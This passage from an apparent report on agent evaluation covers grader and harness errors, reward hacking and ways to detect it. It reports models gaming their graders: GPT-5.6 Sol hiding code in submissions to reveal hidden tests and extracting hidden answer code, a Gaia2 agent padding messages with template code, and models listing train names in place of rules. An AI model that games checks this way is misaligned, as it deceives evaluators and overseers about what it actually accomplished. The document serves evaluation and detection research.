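An agent can also lose because the evaluation harness never called the grader. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reports this problem on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public leaderboard that runs many models through a shared evaluation harness. HAL had run nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, which was written for the benchmark, and the Generalist, HAL's own all-purpose scaffold. In the published results for the 41 of 50 tasks that involve the airline's database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling overall, and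 lower with eight of the nine models.

τ-bench grades a run only when the conversation formally ends. That happens when the agent uses a tool that ends it, such as a transfer to a human agent, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist works through the task on its own, sends the customer one closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't answer that message with the stop signal, so the conversation never formally ends, the grader never checks the database, and the harness stores a zero. The grader had judged 98% of Tool-Calling's runs and 51% of the Generalist's.

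Liu replayed the saved actions from the ungraded runs and applied the benchmark's own grading rule, without rerunning any agent. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 while Tool-Calling's accuracy barely changed, so the 13-point gap between them became a tie.

Most of the new passes come from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database, where even an agent that does nothing can pass. Some of them could be false positives, but Tool-Calling had already been getting passes under the same lenient rule. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.33. The correction added 23 passes there, all from runs in which the agent had made the required change but the harness had recorded a failure.

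The correction is weaker evidence about individual models. The Generalist still trails Tool-Calling for seven of the nine, usually by a few points, and the order of the two scaffolds changes only for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model has just 40 to 82 Generalist runs on these tasks, so Liu relies only on the direction of the shift. The scaffolds also differ in other ways. For example, Tool-Calling puts the airline's policy in the model's instructions, whereas the Generalist has to open a file to read it.

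Liu found two more errors in HAL's records. In 70 of 134 sets of results, the software had counted the same model calls twice and reported exactly double the true usage. One entry listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. In 46 other sets the reported usage was correct, so the error changed which agents looked cheap.

The other error affects the archived runs. τ-bench's grader works out the correct end state by replaying the reference solution in the same environment that the agent used, and the environment adds those actions to the agent's list. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the complete reference solution appeared even though the agent had used no tools. A team that used these records for supervised fine-tuning would be training its agent partly on the grader's actions.

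Liu reported the three problems on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a HAL maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all of them and added notes to the leaderboard. The airline page now describes the Generalist's scores as a lower bound that readers can't compare directly with Tool-Calling's. As of 3 November, the scores, costs and archived records had not changed.

Reporting the graded fraction, the share of runs that reached the grader, would have exposed the grading problem. Liu recommends that leaderboards include it, because few readers would draw conclusions from "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%". Such reporting is rare. Liu cites *Rollout Cards*, by Masters, Liu and Albrecht, which checked 50 code repositories and found none that reported failed or skipped runs.

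In the invented comparison of methods A and B, the grader judged all 60 attempts by each agent. If it had skipped some and recorded them as zeros, this might have lowered A's score more than B's. Reinforcement learning would have rewarded B's agent for ending its runs in a way that triggers grading, while A's agent would have copied the endings in its training examples, whether or not they triggered grading.

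### Grading the same runs again

When maintainers correct a benchmark's grader, old results need to be re-graded. Liu re-graded saved runs from τ²-bench with several versions of its grading code and found a different problem in each of three sets of tasks.

For the banking tasks, the maintainers announced the change and warned that old and new scores were not comparable. Liu found that no pass became a failure, but the new grades still reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs among 17 submissions and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

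An earlier release had changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Its notes listed the changes but not their effect on comparisons. Among 800 saved runs, 77 verdicts flipped, some in each direction, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

The telecom tasks exposed an error in the re-grading itself. In these tasks the simulated user also has tools, except in a solo mode where the agent handles everything. The re-grading program detects solo mode by checking for one agent's name. Four files came from a closely related solo agent with a different name, so the program rebuilt the environment without the user's tools, and every saved action that needed them failed. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The program printed warnings about individual actions but reported no error and still produced a score. As of 3 November, the τ²-bench maintainers had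 not replied to Liu's report, and an outside contributor's fix was waiting for approval.

A change in ranking doesn't by itself prove that a correction mattered, because close neighbours on a leaderboard are often statistically tied. Dong and colleagues found that stricter tests reversed the order of 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs on SWE-bench Verified, but deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many.

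Sometimes even the original grader doesn't reproduce a recorded score. When Sediqin and colleagues re-ran the graders of Agents' Last Exam on saved outputs, they found contradictions in both directions, including recorded passes that now scored zero. They then applied a stricter rule, counting a recorded pass only if the grader reproduced it, the answer came from traceable work, the agent made no serious false claim about its result, and the result held over five runs. Of 84 recorded passes, 19 met all four conditions.

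Correcting a grader can enlarge a reported gain as well as shrink it. GDP.pdf is a benchmark of questions about professional PDF documents, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion in its rubric. With the published rubrics, Mehta and Chen's training on documents raised the model's score from 10.4% to 24.2%, a gain of 13.8 points. An audit then judged 49 criteria to be broken and found that 27 others needed clearer grading instructions. With the broken criteria removed and the unclear ones re-graded, the score rose from 12.4% to 31.0%, a gain of 18.6 points.

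Under all-criteria-met scoring, a correct answer fails if the rubric contains even one criterion it can't meet. Such a criterion therefore lowers scores most for an agent that meets all the others, which the trained model did more often than the original model. After the correction, the trained model's score rose by 6.8 points and the original model's by 2.0. If the benchmark had used the mean share of criteria met, one broken criterion in a rubric of ten would have lowered either model's score on that question by at most 10 percentage points.

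The larger figure warrants caution because Surge AI built both the benchmark and the training data, and language models carried out the audit after reading both models' answers. Removing criteria also makes a rubric more lenient, so a mistaken removal could create false positives. Mehta and Chen use the smaller gain as their headline figure but report both, which lets readers see how much depends on the audit.

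### What to do with runs in which the agent cheated

When evaluators catch an agent exploiting the grader, they can count the run as a failure, count it as a pass, or discard it. In June 2026, METR (2026) published the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under each of these three rules. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with 50% probability, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

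METR counts grader exploitation as cheating, along with any strategy that the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR counted detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
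|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The choice also affects the model's rank. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a horizon of 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, both from Anthropic. A horizon of 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It believes the model is not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend.

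Each of these rules for scoring runs in which the agent cheated can skew the result. Counting these runs as passes measures how well an agent gets a score by any means. Counting them as failures is right if the question is whether the agent did the work, but the agent might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had not been there. The result also depends on how much cheating the evaluators detect, because undetected cheating still counts as success. Discarding the runs removes more data from some tasks than from others. In METR's case, it left no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide.

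The same choice could decide the invented comparison. Suppose 8 of B's 32 passes came from cheating and none of A's 26 did. If the team accepts those passes, B leads 53.3% to 43.3%. If it counts them as failures, B has 24 passes out of 60, or 40.0%, and A leads. If it discards the 8 runs, B has 24 passes out of 52, or 46.2%, and leads again.

### Two harnesses and two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that an agent must work out without instructions. In September 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model. ARC Prize had used two programs that differ in what the model can remember from one step to the next. It calls these programs harnesses, but in this report's terms they are scaffolds.

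With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and summarizes long conversations when they outgrow the available space. The two best scores came from different reasoning settings, but the gap remains when both harnesses use the same setting. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%.

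OpenAI had described the cause two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

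The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared that 38.3% with the 30.2% of Claude Opus 5, the previous record holder. The two scores came from different sets of games as well as different harnesses, so they don't show which model was better. OpenAI's figure is for the public games, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% with the official harness, compared with 7.8% on the official leaderboard.

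A similar mismatch occurred when Astra came out. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a gap of 92 points. With the Standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, a gap of 55 points. Astra is still far ahead, but 37 of the 92 points come from the change of harness.

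Neither harness is obviously fairer. The Standard harness gives every model the same interface, and ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI replies that it trains and deploys its models to keep their reasoning, so a harness that deletes it is testing a product nobody uses. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the benchmark. He concedes that this creates "a potential parity issue" between providers, but accepts it if the settings and cost are clearly reported. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores, labelled by harness. These labels matter more as scores rise. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed several models above 97%. Readers can't sensibly compare those scores with Astra's 62.7% without knowing the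 harness.

OpenAI's argument also applies to comparisons between training methods. Running both agents in the same scaffold removes one difference, but the scaffold may still suit one agent's training better. Mehta and Chen's coding model gained 6.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in a scaffold it had trained in and 1.6 points in one it had not, and the interval for the smaller gain includes zero. If the team in the invented comparison trained B in one scaffold and recorded A's examples in another, testing both agents in B's scaffold could give B an advantage unrelated to reinforcement learning.

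## When does a grader's error favour one training method over another?

A grader's error favours a training method if the grader passes wrong work more often for that method's agent, or rejects correct work more often for the other method's agent. A short formula gives the size of the effect.

Let p be an agent's true success rate and q its observed pass rate. The grader passes a share s of the true successes and a share f of the true failures, so

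q = p·s + (1 − p)·f

If agents A and B have the same s and the same f, subtracting A's pass rate from B's gives

q_B − q_A = (s − f)(p_B − p_A)

The expected measured gap is the true gap multiplied by s − f. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 7. The measured gap is zero if f equals s and reverses only if f exceeds s. These are expected scores, so the worse agent can still score higher by luck in a single run of 60 tasks.

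Now suppose the agents have the same true success rate p but different error rates. The gap is then

q_B − q_A = p(s_B − s_A) + (1 − p)(f_B − f_A)

The two agents in the first section both had a true success rate of 40%, but their scores differed by 9 points because their f differed by 0.15. At a true success rate of 80%, the same difference in f would separate their scores by only 3 points, because there would be fewer failures for the grader to pass. Differences in f therefore matter most on hard benchmarks, and differences in s matter most on easy ones.

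Two agents can have different values of f under the same grader, even if neither has learned anything about the grader, because f is an average over the tasks that each agent fails. Suppose a grader checks the due date on some kinds of bill and not on others. An agent that gets due dates wrong mostly on the unchecked kinds will have a higher f than one that gets them wrong mostly on the checked kinds.

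### An audit of the invented comparison

In the invented comparison, the team now audits all 60 runs of each system by inspecting the records that each run left behind. It finds 5 false positives for B, of which 4 are on new instances of the training templates and 1 is on a new template. It finds 1 for A, on a new instance, and none for H. There are no false negatives, so s is 1 for all three. (The 8 cheating runs in the previous section were a separate supposition.)

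| | Reported passes | False passes | True passes | True failures | f | False share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script H | 18 | 0 | 18 | 42 | 0/42 (0%) | 0/18 (0%) |
| Method A | 26 | 1 | 25 | 35 | 1/35 (2.9%) | 1/26 (3.8%) |
| Method B | 32 | 5 | 27 | 33 | 5/33 (15.2%) | 5/32 (15.6%) |

After correcting the grader's errors, B's lead over A falls from 6 tasks to 2, or from 10 percentage points to 3.3. Most of the drop comes from new instances, where B's count falls from 17 to 13 and A's from 13 to 12. On new templates, B's count falls from 10 to 9 and A's stays at 8. In the new application, the agents remain tied at 5.

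For B, f and the false share of passes are nearly equal only because B happened to have about as many true failures as reported passes. Readers can use the false share to decide how much to reduce a score. For example, taking 15.6% off B's 32 passes leaves 27. Comparing f between the two agents shows whether the grader was equally lenient towards their failures.

Correcting both agents' scores with one pooled error rate assumes that the grader's error doesn't favour either agent, which is what the team needs to find out. The grader passed 6 of the 68 failures by A and B together, so the pooled f is 8.8%. When s is 1, the true success rate is p = (q − f)/(1 − f). Using the pooled f in this formula widens the gap between the agents from 10 points to 11, but the audited gap is 3.3 points.

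At these error rates, B could also have scored higher than A despite being the worse agent. If B had truly completed 21 tasks, four fewer than A, the grader would have wrongly passed about 6 of its 39 failures, giving B about 27 reported passes to A's 26. However, the six false positives actually observed, five for B and one for A, are too few to estimate either rate precisely, and chance could account for some of the difference between the agents' false positives.

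### Why reinforcement learning against the grader can raise f

Method B's agent tries variations and keeps whatever the grader passes, which Method A's agent can't do because it never receives the grader's verdicts on its own attempts.

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model makes a group of attempts at each task. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes the behaviour in that attempt more or less likely.

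Suppose B's agent attempts the Harrow Paper bill eight times. Two attempts are correct, one has the wrong due date but passes, and five fail. Each of the three passing attempts has an advantage of about 1.29, so training reinforces the wrong date as strongly as the right one. If the attempt with the wrong date is the only one of the eight to pass, its advantage rises to about 2.65 and training reinforces only the error.

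Some grader errors hinder reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader error in training and distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Random errors occur at a fixed rate whatever the answer looks like, while systematic errors depend on some property of the answer. With random errors, the average reward follows the same formula as the observed pass rate. Subtracting the group average removes f and leaves a weaker learning signal, scaled by s − f.

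Models can often learn from a very weak signal. In one study in the survey, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which reduces s − f to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% without the flips, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped. Random reward errors can therefore make method B look worse than it would with a better grader, without affecting A's training.

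Systematic false positives are the errors that can inflate B's score. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training raises the pass rate while true success falls. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check.) This happens when false passes increase by more than total passes. For example, if the pass rate rises from 50% to 60% while the false share of passes rises from 10% to 30%, true success drops from 45% to 42%.

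They identify two causes of a growing false share. First, wrong passes contribute to each training update in proportion to how common they already are, so a growing share tends to keep growing. Second, an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones may favour wrong passes even more. For instance, an agent that learns to fill in every field of a bill will produce more correct bills, but it may also produce more complete-looking bills with wrong dates. This second effect can also shrink the false share.

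Moya and colleagues also prove that a monitor can't detect the problem from the training record alone. The grader could give the same verdicts whether every passing answer is correct or some are wrong. Training would produce the same answers, rewards and updates in both cases, so a monitor couldn't use them to tell the cases apart. The proof assumes that the monitor has no information about correctness beyond the grader's verdicts. A person who reads the answers, or a second and better set of tests, supplies that information.

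### Rewarding errors the model already made

When a grader rewards wrong work, the agent may learn to exploit the grader through behaviour it almost never showed before training. Alternatively, the grader may keep passing mistakes that the untrained model already made, in which case the reward is too high but training hasn't taught the agent anything about the grader.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Zhang trained one model with the original tests as the reward and another with only the extra tests. Both arms used the same starting model, the same 250 training tasks, the same five random seeds and 400 steps of GRPO. Zhang fixed the main analysis before collecting the data.

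During training, the original tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the extra tests. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both arms on 292 tasks that were not in training. The arm trained on the extra tests was ahead by 0.20 points, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The upper bound is about half of the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest negligible gap. Both arms scored 2.3 to 2.9 points higher than the untrained model on the held-out MBPP tasks, so failed training does not explain the small gap.

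The two rewards come from different tests, so the 8.37 points mostly reflect how lenient the original tests were. A reader who took training reward as a measure of ability would have preferred the wrong arm.

Three findings suggest that the model was not learning to exploit the tests, although Zhang labels this part of the analysis exploratory:

- About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, and this share was nearly the same in the first and last quarters of training.
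- The untrained models already made the same mistakes. Zhang compared 11 recurring errors before and after training, looking only at programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. On average across three model families, 9 of the 11 were at least as common before training.
- On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different from one another. A model that had found a trick would probably have repeated it.

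In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program failed the extra tests, so training could favour wrong programs. But where correct and wrong programs both passed, they received the same credit, so training did not favour the wrong ones over the correct ones.

The extra tests are also imperfect. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong (interval 36.4% to 60.5%). Most of the others failed because of defects in the extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

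f can change even when the false share of passes stays constant. If that share stays at 15% while the pass rate rises from 50% to 60%, f rises from 13% to 18%, because there are more false passes and fewer attempts that really failed. The effect would be slight for gains as small as those on Zhang's held-out tasks, but it would matter for a method that raised the pass rate a lot.

Zhang repeated the experiment with two more model families and found the same concentration of false positives on tasks with weak tests. All the models are small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. In longer runs of 800 steps on two of the families, Zhang also found no growth in the share of groups where only wrong programs passed, but for one of the two, the statistical test would have missed a rise of four points about 63% of the time. The tasks also call for a single short program, so the result doesn't show what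 happens when an agent has many steps and tools that could lead it to find a flaw by chance.

### Training that found the flaw

Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta in which an agent uses simulated phone apps such as email, a calendar and contacts. Its grader compares each action that changes something with a reference action, and a judge model decides whether free text, such as a message, is equivalent. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) report using this grader as the reward for reinforcement learning. In search tasks, where the only graded action is to send the user an answer, the agent learned to fill its message with increasingly complicated template code. One message was supposed to name the contact with whom the user had the most events. The judge passed it even though it contained nested instructions for counting events instead of a name.

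The team stopped the exploit by adding a check on the message's style. They do not report the model's size or the length of training for this result, so the case shows that a model can find such a flaw during training, but not how quickly.

The same grader looks excellent on 450 runs that people had labelled by hand. Of the runs it passed, 99% were correct (a false share of 1%), and it passed 95% of the correct runs (s = 0.95). But those runs came from various models attempting the benchmark. An agent that trains against the grader produces different failures, so an f measured on one agent's runs may not hold for another's.

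*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploit in logic puzzles. The model receives descriptions of several trains, some travelling east and some west, and must state a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The grader checks whether the rule gives the correct direction for each train. An answer that just lists the eastbound trains by name also passes, though it contains no rule.

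To detect these answers, the team graded each answer a second time with the trains renamed. Renaming breaks an answer that only lists train names, but not one that states a real rule. The team then trained two copies of one base model with the published recipe for Olmo 3, an open family of models. They rewarded one copy using the original grader and the other using the grader that renames the trains.

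Gupta and Joshi found that, with the original grader, a gap between the reward and the score after renaming opened midway through training, at about step 250, and kept widening, reaching 3.5 points on a 10-point scale by step 500. The gap stayed near zero with the renamed trains. Because the two copies differed only in the grader, this is direct evidence that the flaw in the reward caused the behaviour.

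Helff and colleagues also found the shortcut in released models. It appeared in the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, which were trained with rewards of this kind, but not in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, which were not. These models differ in many ways besides their training, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. GPT-5-mini used the shortcut 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, 458 of the 498 shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles. These counts suggest that f can change with the difficulty of the tasks and with how long a model thinks.

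### Which errors training can exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately added flaws to a grader to see which ones do damage. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, with a single pass through the training problems. Because the correct answers are known, they could track the grader's f throughout.

One flawed grader accepted any answer within a certain relative distance of the right one. Its f climbed to nearly 1 by about step 50. After that, almost every attempt passed, so attempts in the same group no longer differed in reward and the model stopped improving. When f and s are both 1, the formula above gives an observed pass rate of 100%, whatever the true success rate.

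Other flawed graders accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model started its answers with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and then make up the code's output. Gupta and Joshi report a true success rate of 64.3% for the "Certainly" model and 0.6% for the "python" model, compared with 85.6% for training with a correct grader. The model didn't learn to use a flaw that took effect only half the time.

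The grader's error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. Some flaws caused a collapse even though f was very low at first. In one comparison, a grader that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the truth caused a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides, and so made more errors, only stopped progress early. The outcome depended on whether the model could easily learn the behaviour that triggered the error and whether that behaviour interfered with the task.

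Reinforcement learning can also raise s without improving the work. When Egashira and colleagues made the grader reject correct answers in a particular format, the model first dropped the format and then learned as usual. Suppose the grader for the office tasks rejects a correct bill if the amount is written "412.5" instead of "412.50". B's agent would learn to include the final zero, while A's agent would write amounts the way its examples did. B would then lead even if both agents entered every bill correctly.

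An error in the reward changes a benchmark score only if its effects carry over to the test tasks. Yue and Vance (2026) studied this in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, using 814 training runs of 120 steps each on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions or said "I don't know", and a judge model graded the responses in many of the runs.

When a judge wrongly rewards individual answers, the model trained with it gains little advantage on new questions. On training questions, one judge rewarded its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, because the model had memorized particular wrong answers that didn't apply to them.

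Errors that affected a whole kind of question did spread to new questions. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The student then refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it could answer before. To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance set the verdicts on those twelve answers by hand, using a grader as lenient overall as the answer key. The student refused 5% of the time when all twelve were accepted and 90% of the time when all twelve were rejected. These errors were false negatives, but the form of an answer also carried over when the grader was too generous. In all eight runs with a grader that rewarded long answers, the student gave long answers to new questions.

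| Study | Models | Training length | What happened to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 400 steps, then 800 in two families | Did not grow |
| Froger and colleagues | Not given with the result | Not given with the result | Agent learned to overwhelm the judge |
| Helff and colleagues | Two copies of one base model | Gap from about step 250 | Grew steadily |
| Egashira and colleagues | 1.7 and 7 billion parameters | One pass through the problems | f near 1 by about step 50 for one flaw |
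| Yue and Vance | 7 to 8 billion parameters | 120 steps | Spread only by kind of question or form of answer |

Small models and short training don't fully explain why Zhang found no exploit, since a model of similar size exploited Egashira's grader within about 50 steps. A likelier explanation is that each of Zhang's weak sets of tests accepted different wrong programs, so no single behaviour would pass many tasks. By contrast, template code could pass many of Gaia2's search tasks, and a list of names works on any of the train puzzles. The experiments compared here differ in other ways too, and nobody has tested this explanation by varying only how widely a flaw applies.

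If this is right, a team can roughly judge the risk from the kind of flaw its grader has. A wrong expected value in one training task will probably distort the reward for that task and little else. A grader that never checks due dates rewards carelessness in the same way on every bill. Four of B's five false passes are on new instances of the training templates, as we would expect from the second kind of flaw. Memorized answers to individual training tasks can't explain these passes, because none of the 60 tasks was in training.

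### Different error rates on SWE-bench Verified

Grader errors also differ between real agents on a public leaderboard. Dong and colleagues studied the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified as of 1 September 2026, using results from a separate project, SWE-ABS, which had re-checked their passing patches (code changes) with stronger tests. The stronger tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, and the figure ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. They found that these differences were larger than sampling noise would produce.

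These figures are the share of passes that are false, and f is much higher. Suppose an agent passes 78% of the tasks, a typical score near the top of the leaderboard, and the stronger tests are right. If 17.7% of its passes are false, it truly solves about 64% of the tasks and fails 36%. The original tests passed it on 14 of those 36 percentage points, so f is about 39%. Two agents that both report 78% could truly solve 70% and 60% if their false shares were at opposite ends of the range.

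The 30 agents differ in their models and scaffolds as well as their training, so the spread can't be attributed to reinforcement learning. Still, the spread means that a single correction for the whole leaderboard would be wrong for many of its entries.

Correcting each agent's score separately still doesn't show which of two closely ranked agents is better. Neighbouring agents are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, while error rates vary between agents by about 2 points. In 11 of the 18 neighbouring pairs with different scores, the two agents' inflation differed significantly and by more than the gap between their scores. Even so, the 8 reversals mentioned in the previous section are well within the 4 to 11 that usually resulted from randomly deleting the same share of passes. The original order of these neighbours was mostly noise, and the corrected order is no more reliable.

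The correction had a clearer effect on which agents belong to the leading group. Before it, 23 of the 30 agents were statistically tied with the leader, and afterwards only five were. The 18 agents that dropped out were still tied with one another in all but one of their 153 pairs.

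## How can grader exploitation be detected?

A pass count doesn't distinguish runs that exploited the grader from other passes, so detecting exploitation requires evidence from outside the grader. Some checks test the grader alone and take almost no effort, while others need new tasks or people to read what the agent did. Testing the grader can show that a flaw exists, but the team has to examine the runs of A's or B's agent to learn whether that agent benefited from it.

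### Testing the grader without an agent

The easiest check is to run the evaluation harness with an agent that does nothing, and again with one that submits an empty answer. If either agent passes a task, the task's grader accepts the starting state, as the graders for many of τ-bench's airline tasks did. The check needs no model and covers every task, but it finds only this one flaw. For example, a grader that ignores due dates would correctly fail an agent that never enters the Harrow Paper bill, so the check would not reveal the problem with dates.

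The next check is to submit solutions already known to be right or wrong. For the Harrow Paper task, someone could save a correct bill, then try several versions with one error each, such as the wrong supplier, the wrong amount, the wrong date or the same bill saved twice. If the version with the wrong date passes, the team has found the flaw in a few minutes. The correct solutions should vary too. For example, one that stores the amount as 412.5 would reveal a grader that accepts only "412.50".

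The share of these wrong solutions that pass does not measure f, because f depends on the failures an agent actually produces. If three of ten hand-made wrong bills pass, but the agent nearly always fails by saving nothing, which the grader rejects, its f is close to zero. The check also covers only errors somebody thought of.

### Having a model inspect the tasks

A language model can check a benchmark's files for contradictions. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called BenchGuard that gives a model each task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment settings. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, it found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed. In one task, the instruction named a different data file from the one the reference solution used.

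The audit found those 12 defects, so they can't show how many others it missed. BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, allows a better test because experts had already reviewed 50 of its tasks and corrected 24 separate issues. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, exactly identified 13 of the 24. Five models together identified 20, for less than $15 in total.

The five models also produced 383 findings, including duplicates, for people to sort through. Most matched none of the experts' corrections, but an unmatched finding isn't necessarily wrong. For example, the expert review did not flag a reference solution that drops two samples the instruction never mentions, but all five models did. We therefore can't use agreement with the experts to measure what share of the findings is correct.

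In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an agent that opens files and runs commands to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major issue in 25.7% of the tasks. Reviewers checked a sample of 56 major findings by hand and fully confirmed 73% of them. In a separate test, the agent found 14 of the 21 issues for which the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently proposed fixes.

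The auditor can also read recorded agent runs. It found more major issues with them than without them on nearly every benchmark where the team tried both. Reviewers fully confirmed 92% of 25 such findings on SWE-bench Verified. The 73% confirmation rate also includes findings from other benchmarks, so the difference may not be due to the recorded runs alone.

Many of the issues behind the 25.7% figure are unclear instructions or missing software, which cause correct work to fail, so the figure is not the share of tasks that agents can exploit. When Wang and colleagues removed the flagged tasks, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Agents must therefore have failed the flagged tasks more often than the rest, whereas we would expect them to fail less often if most of the graders were too lenient.

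Automated audits such as BenchJack have obtained high scores on agent benchmarks without doing the tasks.

### Grading the same work a second way

A second grader helps only if it doesn't share the first one's flaws. Sediqin and colleagues ran the graders of Agents' Last Exam five times on the same saved outputs and got identical verdicts on all 108 tasks. Rerunning a grader can reveal a wrongly recorded score, but a lenient grader will give the same lenient score each time.

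A second, independent grader that scores the same runs by a different method can help detect exploitation. The first grader for the office tasks checks for a bill with the right supplier and amount. A second could list every record that changed during the run and compare that list with the expected changes, which would catch wrong dates and duplicate bills. The team can then inspect the runs on which the graders disagree, since either grader could be wrong. In Zhang's experiment with short Python exercises, fewer than half of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were confirmed as wrong.

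Another way to detect exploitation is to change the task's details without changing its meaning, as Helff and colleagues did when they renamed the trains in their logic puzzles. For the office tasks, the team could use another supplier name, move all the dates by a month, or reorder the fields on the form. An agent that relied on a memorized value would fail, while one that had learned bookkeeping should still pass.

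An honest agent can fail such a variant by chance or because the new layout confuses it, so the team should also repeat the original tasks and compare the two pass rates. Some flaws can also remain in every variant. If the grader never checks due dates, for example, a bill with the wrong date will always pass.

### Planted shortcuts and unsolvable tasks

Some researchers build tasks in which a shortcut leaves clear evidence. *BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gives agents three machine-learning tasks, each with a planted flaw in the data. In one, the agent must predict a number from 50 measurements. Rows from the same source, such as a single user, appear in both the training data and the public test data, so an agent can look up a user's earlier values instead of learning from the measurements. A hidden test set contains only new users, so an agent that relied on the shortcut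 scores well on the public test and badly on the hidden one.

In another task, each label is set by a coin flip, so no legitimate method can average more than 50% accuracy. The correct response is to report that the data contain no pattern.

Two judge models with access to both scores labelled 1,258 runs from seven agents. On average, the judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking, with rates ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate was low partly because it recorded no experiments in some runs. Among its runs with at least one experiment, the rate was 46.8%. An instruction not to rely on leaks or similar shortcuts lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

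In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2026) instead used coding tasks that no honest agent can pass. They altered the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the written description, then told agents to follow the description. One version of each task changes a single expected value, while the other keeps the original test and adds a second test that contradicts it. An agent that passes either version has departed from the description.

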